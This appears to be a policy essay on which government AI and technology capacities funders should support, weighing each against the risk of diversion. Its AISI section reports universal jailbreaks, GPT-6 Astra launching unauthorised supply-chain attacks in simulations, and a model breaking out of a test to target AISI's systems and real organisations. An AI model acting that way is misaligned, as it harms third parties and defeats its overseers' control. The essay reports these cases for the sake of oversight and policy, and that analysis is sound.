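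Some of the OTA's work concerned catastrophic risks. It advised Congress on dismantling nuclear weapons and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1988 it warned that the shield's software might fail catastrophically in the first real attack. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, but many scientists outside the OTA also criticised it, so the OTA's influence is hard to isolate.

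In *In Memoriam*, Representative Amo Houghton (1995) credits one of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) climate change studies with helping Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. He also claims that the office's research on the Soviet bloc showed that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable. Houghton, a Republican, sat on the OTA's board and wrote the tribute the day before the office closed, so his claim about the Soviet bloc deserves some scepticism. Critics found the OTA's reports slow, costly and sometimes biased.

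The OTA would have been hard to misuse, because it ran no weapons or surveillance systems and could not give anyone orders. But it was easy to abolish. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, its former director, in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a 1995 newspaper report. A new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government, and the OTA's opponents argued that other bodies could do its work.

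The GAO, Congress's auditor, took up some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but not until 2002. By 2019 it had produced 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. The OTA's total includes many shorter papers, but the drop in output was still large. In 2019 the GAO opened a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The House voted that year to spend $6 million on reviving the OTA, but the final budget left the money out. Nobody has traced a disaster to the OTA's absence, and Congress cut its own committee staff in the same year it closed the OTA, so the effects of the two cuts are hard to separate.

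### What AISI has found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) resembles the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in that it advises but cannot compel anyone, although it runs its own experiments. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, and it reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in every system it tested. However, the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

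In 2026 its tests covered more ground:

- Leading openly available models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading American closed models at hacking. AISI published this joint assessment with its American counterpart in July, after the White House had stopped the American centre from publishing its own reviews.
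- In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, which means tampering with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The UK AI Security Institute has also warned, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that AI may become harder for people to oversee as it advances.

Companies have changed their products because of this work. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse, and that AISI's work with developers led to fixes. Both companies said in September 2025 that they had improved their safeguards after government testing. But the ten achievements Beaumont lists for the year do not include a delayed or cancelled release.

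Some of these fixes would have happened anyway, because companies test their own models and private organisations can find similar faults. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) ranked four models by how much it would cost to get round their safeguards. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic withstood every attack, while those from Google and xAI failed. AISI had worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be evidence that its help matters. However, companies that invite outside testers may already care more about security.

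### An accident during testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also created a danger. By late September 2026 it had disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. An earlier incident, which AISI reported in July, had given some warning. A model in a faulty, unsolvable test had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

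AISI traced the later incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which had attempted a supply-chain attack. On 1 October AISI described how it had tightened security and what work remained. The incident is a milder version of LawAI's scenario in which a government hacking agent escapes from a test, though here a safety institute was running the test. A government without a testing team could not have caused it. But AISI also found the problem, published it and investigated why the model had behaved that way, which could help other testers avoid the same mistake.

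### AISI's independence

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025), so ministers can change its remit. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and narrowed its work, a few months before the American centre's name changed in a similar way. Unlike that centre, AISI has since published more and received more money. Its report of its own accident, which must have embarrassed ministers, is the best sign that it can publish unwelcome findings, though this depends on the present government tolerating them.

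AISI's independence from the companies is limited because they can refuse to let it test unreleased models. Its December 2025 report combined results from many models, so readers could not easily tell whose safeguards were weakest. AISI has named models more often in 2026, including in its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra. A good test of its independence would be whether it publicly reports a serious fault before a release that the developer does not want to delay.

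### Judging disasters that did not happen

A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a safety programme works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 1% chance of a nuclear accident each year, and that a safety programme either cuts this to 0.2% or has no effect. The chance of 30 years without an accident is about 94% if the programme works and 74% if it does not. After 30 years without an accident, someone who first thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the programme works at only 56%.

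Investigators can learn much more from near misses. At Goldsboro, engineers could trace the arming sequence step by step and see which part had stopped it. Counts of scrapped missiles, or of the hours it takes to break a safeguard, are also useful, but they measure whether a programme did its job, not whether that prevented a catastrophe. These cases also cannot show how often government expertise helps, because they were chosen for their apparent success, just as India's reactor and EternalBlue became famous for the harm that followed.

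AISI could leave better evidence than most of these programmes did. For each model, it could record what it told the developer and when, and what the developer changed before release. It could publish the record once the faults were fixed. Outsiders could then compare the faults AISI found with those the developer had already found.

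## Deciding which capacity to fund

Funders deciding on a grant today cannot wait for AISI to build such a record, but they can check five things about the recipient: whether it also operates the systems it evaluates, who commands it, how much it publishes, whether its staff or equipment could serve other uses, and whether a funder could take the capacity back.

| Case | Operates what it judges | Who commands it | Publishes | Other uses | Can funders withdraw it? | Result |
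|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS reactor | Yes | Indian government | Little | Many | No | Plutonium for a nuclear test |
| NSA and EternalBlue | Yes | Defense Department | Almost nothing | Many | No, once stolen | Damage worldwide |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Yes | President's appointees | Selectively | Many | Only by law | Safety doubts kept quiet |
| Air Force missile estimates | Yes | Air Force | Almost nothing | Winning budgets | No | Count about 50 times too high |
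| Sandia's warhead safety work | Yes | Weapons agencies | Almost nothing | Many | No | Safer weapons, after long delays |
| Project Vela | Partly | Pentagon | A lot | Few | Partly | Better detection of nuclear tests |
| NIST encryption standard | No | Commerce Department | A lot | Few | Yes | A weakness, reportedly from the NSA |
| Nunn–Lugar programme | No | Pentagon | A lot | Few | Yes | Thousands of warheads out of service |
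| Church Committee | No | Senate | A lot | Few | Yes | Abuses exposed |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No | Both parties in Congress | A lot | Few | Yes | Advice, then closure |
| CAISSI | No | Commerce Department and White House | Little since June 2026 | Some | Yes | Staff and two directors lost |
| AISI | No | A British ministry | A lot | Some | Yes | Faults fixed, one accident |

Five of the bodies operated what they judged. Each also had many other uses for its work or something to gain from it, and none was very open. Four of the five cases ended badly. The exception is Sandia, whose engineers spent years arguing with the armed forces they served.

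Bodies that only judged other people's work did less harm, and their usual problem was weakness. NIST accepted a flawed method, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and the White House stopped CAISSI from publishing. Such bodies are as easy for a hostile government to close as they are for a funder to leave. Short grants therefore suit a computing cluster, where the main danger is misuse, better than a testing team, where it is a lack of protection.

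Twelve cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. Ten of them are American, and most became well known because something went very right or very wrong. Bad features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell whether secrecy or self-judgement did the damage. Some entries are debatable, such as the "no" for AISI in the first column, since AISI was running the agents that caused its accident.

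### A break-even rule

Suppose a capacity lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *b* if it is used as intended and raises that chance by *h* if someone diverts it. If the chance of diversion is *p*, funding it lowers the expected risk when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph*, which means *p* must be below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If diversion would do four times as much harm as the intended use would do good, the limit is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it would do nine times as much, the limit is 10%.

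All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody can measure *b* or *h* for an AI testing team. But a funder who writes down rough guesses will see which guess the decision depends on.

Secrecy lowers *b* because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in secret work. It raises *p* because diversion is more likely when fewer people would notice it, and it raises *h* because diversion can go on for longer. If secrecy cut *b* by a quarter and raised *h* by half, the limit would fall from 20% to about 11%.

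General-purpose compute mainly raises *p* and *h*, because new users can use it to run whatever the leader wants most. A seismograph station is far less useful for anything other than detecting earthquakes or explosions.

A dual mission raises *p* because the agency can redirect the capacity without transferring it to another body. Suppose a separate testing body has a 3% chance each year of having its capacity diverted to another purpose, while an agency that also carries out attacks has an 8% chance. Over five years, the chances are 14% and 34%, so only the separate body stays under a limit of 20%. A two-year grant to the agency would also stay under the limit, at 15%, but only if the capacity ended with the funding. Rented computing time would end then, but the staff would keep what they had learned.

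*h* should include only the harm that a grant adds. The American armed forces can hire their own engineers, so ten testers who moved there would add little to what the military can already do. The same ten people could make a large difference to a small police state that had no AI experts.

Refusing to fund a capacity can also increase risk. If the risk would rise by *n* without the new capacity, the limit becomes (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *h*), where all three are measured against today's risk. With *h* four times *b* and *n* half of *b*, the limit rises from 20% to 30%. Vaintrob gives a reason to expect *n* to grow. If AI progress speeds up, a government that stays the same number of years behind private companies will fall further behind them in ability.

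The easiest term to exaggerate is *n*, because an applicant can always describe a terrible future in which nobody funded the project. A funder should count only the part of the gap that private auditors, universities or another country's institute would not fill.

### What funders already ask

Private funders ask applicants about misuse but do not set a limit on it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, told applicants to consider how others could misuse their work and whether it could worsen other extreme risks. The other criteria were a believable plan for reducing the danger, a good record, sound judgement and value for money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) used the same five criteria in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026.

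Both funders start with small, short grants. Longview expected to give between $100,000 and $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and Coefficient Giving typically prefers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Either may give more once a project has shown results. The short terms give them regular chances to stop, much like a sunset clause, which ends a programme unless somebody renews it. Coefficient Giving also has a higher standard for money an organisation can spend as it likes. The same caution makes sense for grants to governments.

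Both calls rely too heavily on applicants to describe the dangers of their own projects. The Air Force's missile estimates show how badly people can judge a question when their budget depends on the answer. A funder could also ask somebody who would suffer from a diversion, such as a civil liberties lawyer, about the dangers. The order of questions also matters. Coefficient Giving's first stage concentrates on the applicant's plan, record and judgement, and most of the work on risks comes later, when a reviewer may already like the proposal.

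Longview recognises that some of its own priorities have dual uses. For example, it wants better ways to detect AI models that are secretly loyal to one person, but warns that a state could use the same methods to control how companies train their models. Another priority is to spread computing capacity among allied democracies and keep them well ahead of authoritarian rivals, which Longview thinks would make power less likely to become concentrated. This needs equal care because, although spreading the capacity could make a coup in one country less dangerous to the others, trying to stay ahead could intensify a race. The work Longview invited on this subject was research, which is much easier to stop than a data centre.

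Government funds for AI adoption have other priorities. The American Technology Modernization Fund (TMF, 2026) asked agencies for projects that would prepare their data, test particular uses of AI, or build secure tools "at agency enterprise scale". Some of the tests were meant to help agencies work out their own safeguards. A system that speeds up benefit claims and one that selects people for arrest could both fit the fund's description, so any limits on use would have to be in the individual award.

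### Rules for public computers

A duty to publish is the most useful rule for preventing the diversion of public compute. Users of the pilot National AI Research Resource must make their results open and publishable, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. They submit short reports after one month and six months, then a final report, and normally finish within a year. ACCESS, a programme that gives American researchers time on shared supercomputers, also does not support confidential work. A weapons programme could hardly follow such rules, so a government that wanted to use the machines for one would first have to change the rules, and researchers would notice.

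The American pilot also has a secure track for sensitive data, led by the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. Medical researchers need that privacy, but it would also make diversion easier to hide. The National Science Foundation is now turning the pilot into permanent infrastructure after more than 800 research projects. The foundation will pay $35 million over five years for an operations centre, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run it. Whether the permanent rules keep the duty to publish matters more to the risk of diversion than the size of the award.

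Britain relies more on quotas. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), from the country's main public research funder, offered up to 8 million hours of chip time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The largest award, 1.4 million hours, equals about 160 chips running non-stop for a year, which is enough for serious research but far too little to train a frontier model. Applicants judge one another's proposals, partly on whether the research is ethical and responsible, though few are likely to be experts on misuse.

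The government can pause anyone's access to make room for "urgent national requirements", a phrase the guidance does not define. In a pandemic, this power would let vaccine researchers go first, but ministers could also use it to clear other users off the machine for a hacking operation without changing any rule.

The European Union widened the purpose of its planned AI "gigafactories" before it had chosen where to build them. The European Commission announced these very large computing centres for training advanced models in April 2025. That December, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) described them as future "key infrastructure" for AI in defence technologies. The same law made an exception to the rule that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must fund only civil work. European governments had a good reason, since Russia was at war with Ukraine, and they made the change in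 a public law. Still, a funder who had relied on the gigafactories' civil purpose would have seen it widen within a year.

Four weeks later, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) set out how to control the gigafactories. It has two promising safeguards. The operator must submit an audit report and usage data every year, and it must get a public body's approval before significantly changing a gigafactory's strategic purpose.

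Both safeguards have gaps. The yearly data on use cover only the EU's own computing time, which matches its share of the investment and is at most about 17% under the standard arrangement. National governments must contribute at least as much as the EU, and separate agreements with them will set their own reporting requirements, but the remaining time belongs to the companies and other partners that run the centre. The body that approves a change of purpose consists of the European Commission and the governments that pay, so those governments would help decide on their own requests for more military work. They will also set special rules for projects related to security.

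The Genesis Mission, the American programme for AI in science, is at the other extreme. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that the president told the Energy Department to combine open, federally funded and proprietary data in one AI platform. The platform will run on open and classified systems and connect ordinary research facilities with those of the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. National security is one of the mission's stated aims, so military use would not count as diversion. A legislator who wanted to fund only the science would need separate machines, or at least separate accounts, for each use.

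### Seven proposals

The verdicts below are for a democracy with working courts and an independent legislature.

| Proposal | Verdict | What would reverse it | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries for public evaluators | Fund | Leaders can hide findings or reassign staff at will | A duty to publish |
| Audit staff for legislatures | Fund first | Auditors start to collect files on citizens | A separate mandate, limited to officials' conduct |
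| A standby corps of outside experts | Fund a small version | Leaders can extend a call-up or choose any task | A sunset clause for every call-up |
| A public research cluster | Fund, with conditions | The government can take it over without notice | Logged compute |
| Classified testing by an intelligence agency | Do not expand as now arranged | A civilian body gets equal access and can object | Outside audit |
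| Military adoption | Do not fund as protection against catastrophe | Binding limits take effect and a rival's lead is the greater danger | A separate mandate for testers |
| A national project to build superintelligence | Do not fund | Rivals reach a verified agreement and independent experts accept the method of control | Outside audit, with power to stop the project |

An evaluation team has some dangerous knowledge, but the agencies most likely to misuse it can hire similar people themselves, so diverting the team would add fairly little harm. AISI currently passes the test for funding, but CAISI does not, because the White House has stopped it from publishing and can apparently direct its staff informally.

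More money for CAISI would be a good investment if it came with a legal duty to publish its findings. The law could let the centre withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it, while still requiring the centre to disclose that it found one. Private donors have fewer options because American law generally forbids outsiders to supplement federal salaries. Donors could pay independent testers, who would also be useful if CAISI lost more staff.

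**Auditors** come first because they are hard to misuse and could expose diversion elsewhere. The more an executive automates, the more a legislature loses if it has nobody who can read the records. Forethought argues that AI agents could be easier to audit than human officials, because they create records automatically and often write out their reasoning, which other AI systems could scan for suspicious behaviour. That advantage may shrink, because AISI warns that AI could become harder to oversee. Auditors will therefore need records of what an agent did as well as its explanation.

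Longview suggests in its call that the private information in these records be protected by limiting what the records may be used for and giving judges control over access.

In normal times, members of a reserve corps of experts would work at their ordinary jobs, where no leader could give them orders. Most of the danger comes during an emergency, when the government would have a strong reason to use them and an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Each call-up should therefore end automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the legislature extends it.

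Vaintrob suggests seconding outside teams under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American law that lets agencies borrow staff, though not from ordinary companies. This limit excludes many experts but also reduces conflicts of interest. A funder could start with a few dozen experts, pay for their training and joint exercises, and see whether agencies would call on them.

On a public cluster, a compute log records who ran each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The log would quickly show if an unfamiliar user was using half the machine or more. It would show much less about a small job, because training a medical model and training a surveillance model can look alike from outside. Logs work best with quotas, published results and occasional inspections.

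Some results are too dangerous to publish, particularly in biology, but the operator could still publish the user's name, the general subject and the amount of computing time. A log of the EU's gigafactories should also cover every party's computing time, since a company or national government could divert its own share without the diversion appearing in the EU's records.

The government needs some classified tests, because publishing every test could help attackers and having no tests would have serious consequences. But the June 2026 order gave the NSA much of the work on hacking, under rules that are still secret.

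A civilian team with the same security clearances could do part of the testing and see all of the results. Its auditors would check the NSA's access logs and how the NSA reports flaws. If the team existed only on paper, or had too few experts to disagree with the NSA, the verdict would stay the same.

**Military adoption.** The break-even rule fits this proposal badly because military use is the purpose, so the danger comes from the intended use as well as from diversion. Forethought notes that American forces have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran. Some other uses, such as protecting military networks or catching false alarms, could lower the risk, but giving one commander a large autonomous force would raise it.

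A legislature may still have good reasons to pay for military AI. Forethought accepts that rules can slow adoption and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. But people who fund military AI should justify it as national defence and not count it as AI safety spending. Within that budget, the best purchase is a testing office outside the command that wants the weapon, with the power to keep an unreliable system out of service.

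**A superintelligence project** has the worst combination of features: secrecy, enormous general-purpose compute, and leaders who would judge their own work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate both a national project and the present system of lightly regulated companies as highly likely to lose control of AI. They expect a national project to carry less risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists, because fewer people would have the models, but more risk of war and of a lasting dictatorship. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, so they are unlikely to have rated a national project too favourably.

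Their list of what such a project would have to do is useful even to someone who doubts the ratings. It would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, control the AI, turn it into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If it had an independent 90% chance of managing each of these, its chance of managing all seven would be only 48%.

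A donor could still pay for safeguards in case a government goes ahead. Forethought expects officials to create such a project during a crisis and to use whatever plan already exists, so it wants that plan to include outside audits, an end date, and guaranteed access that keeps a single company from controlling everything. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that staff should have to report dangerous abilities well before the point where the project must stop. She also wants a dissent procedure that resolves complaints instead of just recording them, with a representative who speaks for anonymous staff. But a ready-made plan might make officials more willing to begin, so it should also state what evidence would lead them to abandon the project.

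### Other regimes and the next government

Most of these conclusions reverse in a country where the ruler controls the courts and the legislature. The ruler can appoint the auditors and ignore a duty to publish. A public computing cluster or a team of AI experts would probably strengthen the police. Longview concentrates on democracies because it thinks outsiders have much less chance of influencing how authoritarian governments use AI, though it accepts proposals to try.

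Some help to an authoritarian government could still pass the test. The Nunn–Lugar programme reduced the danger from Russian weapons, and its success didn't depend on Russia becoming a stable democracy. For AI, the nearest equivalents are emergency contacts between governments, ways to check compliance with an international agreement, and better protection against the theft of dangerous models. Each has a narrow purpose, and the first two also benefit the country that pays. Protection against theft needs more care, because it would help the ruler retain a powerful model as well as keep terrorists from getting it.

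A democratic government may also lose power before a grant ends. Suppose the present government has a 5% chance of diverting a capacity and its likely successor has a 40% chance. If the successor has a 50% chance of taking over during the grant, the overall chance of diversion is about 24%. The grant would then fail the 20% test, even though the present government easily passes it.

A funder can reduce this danger by making grants for computing time and borrowed staff end at the next election unless renewed. Doing the same for testers and auditors would do more harm than good, because a hostile new government could get rid of them by doing nothing. Their funding should continue through the election, and the law should protect their leaders and their right to publish.

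Democratic control of the US Congress from January 2027 will make legislative auditors more valuable. Each chamber can divide money among its own committees, so it could hire some technical staff without a new law. Those auditors should work for both parties from the start, or the next Republican majority will have good reason to dismiss them.

Requiring CAISSI to publish will be harder because the requirement needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress could attach it to the larger budget that members of both parties have already discussed. If the president accepted the money but rejected the requirement, Congress could still pay for independent testing elsewhere and keep CAISSI's increase small until CAISSI publishes again.
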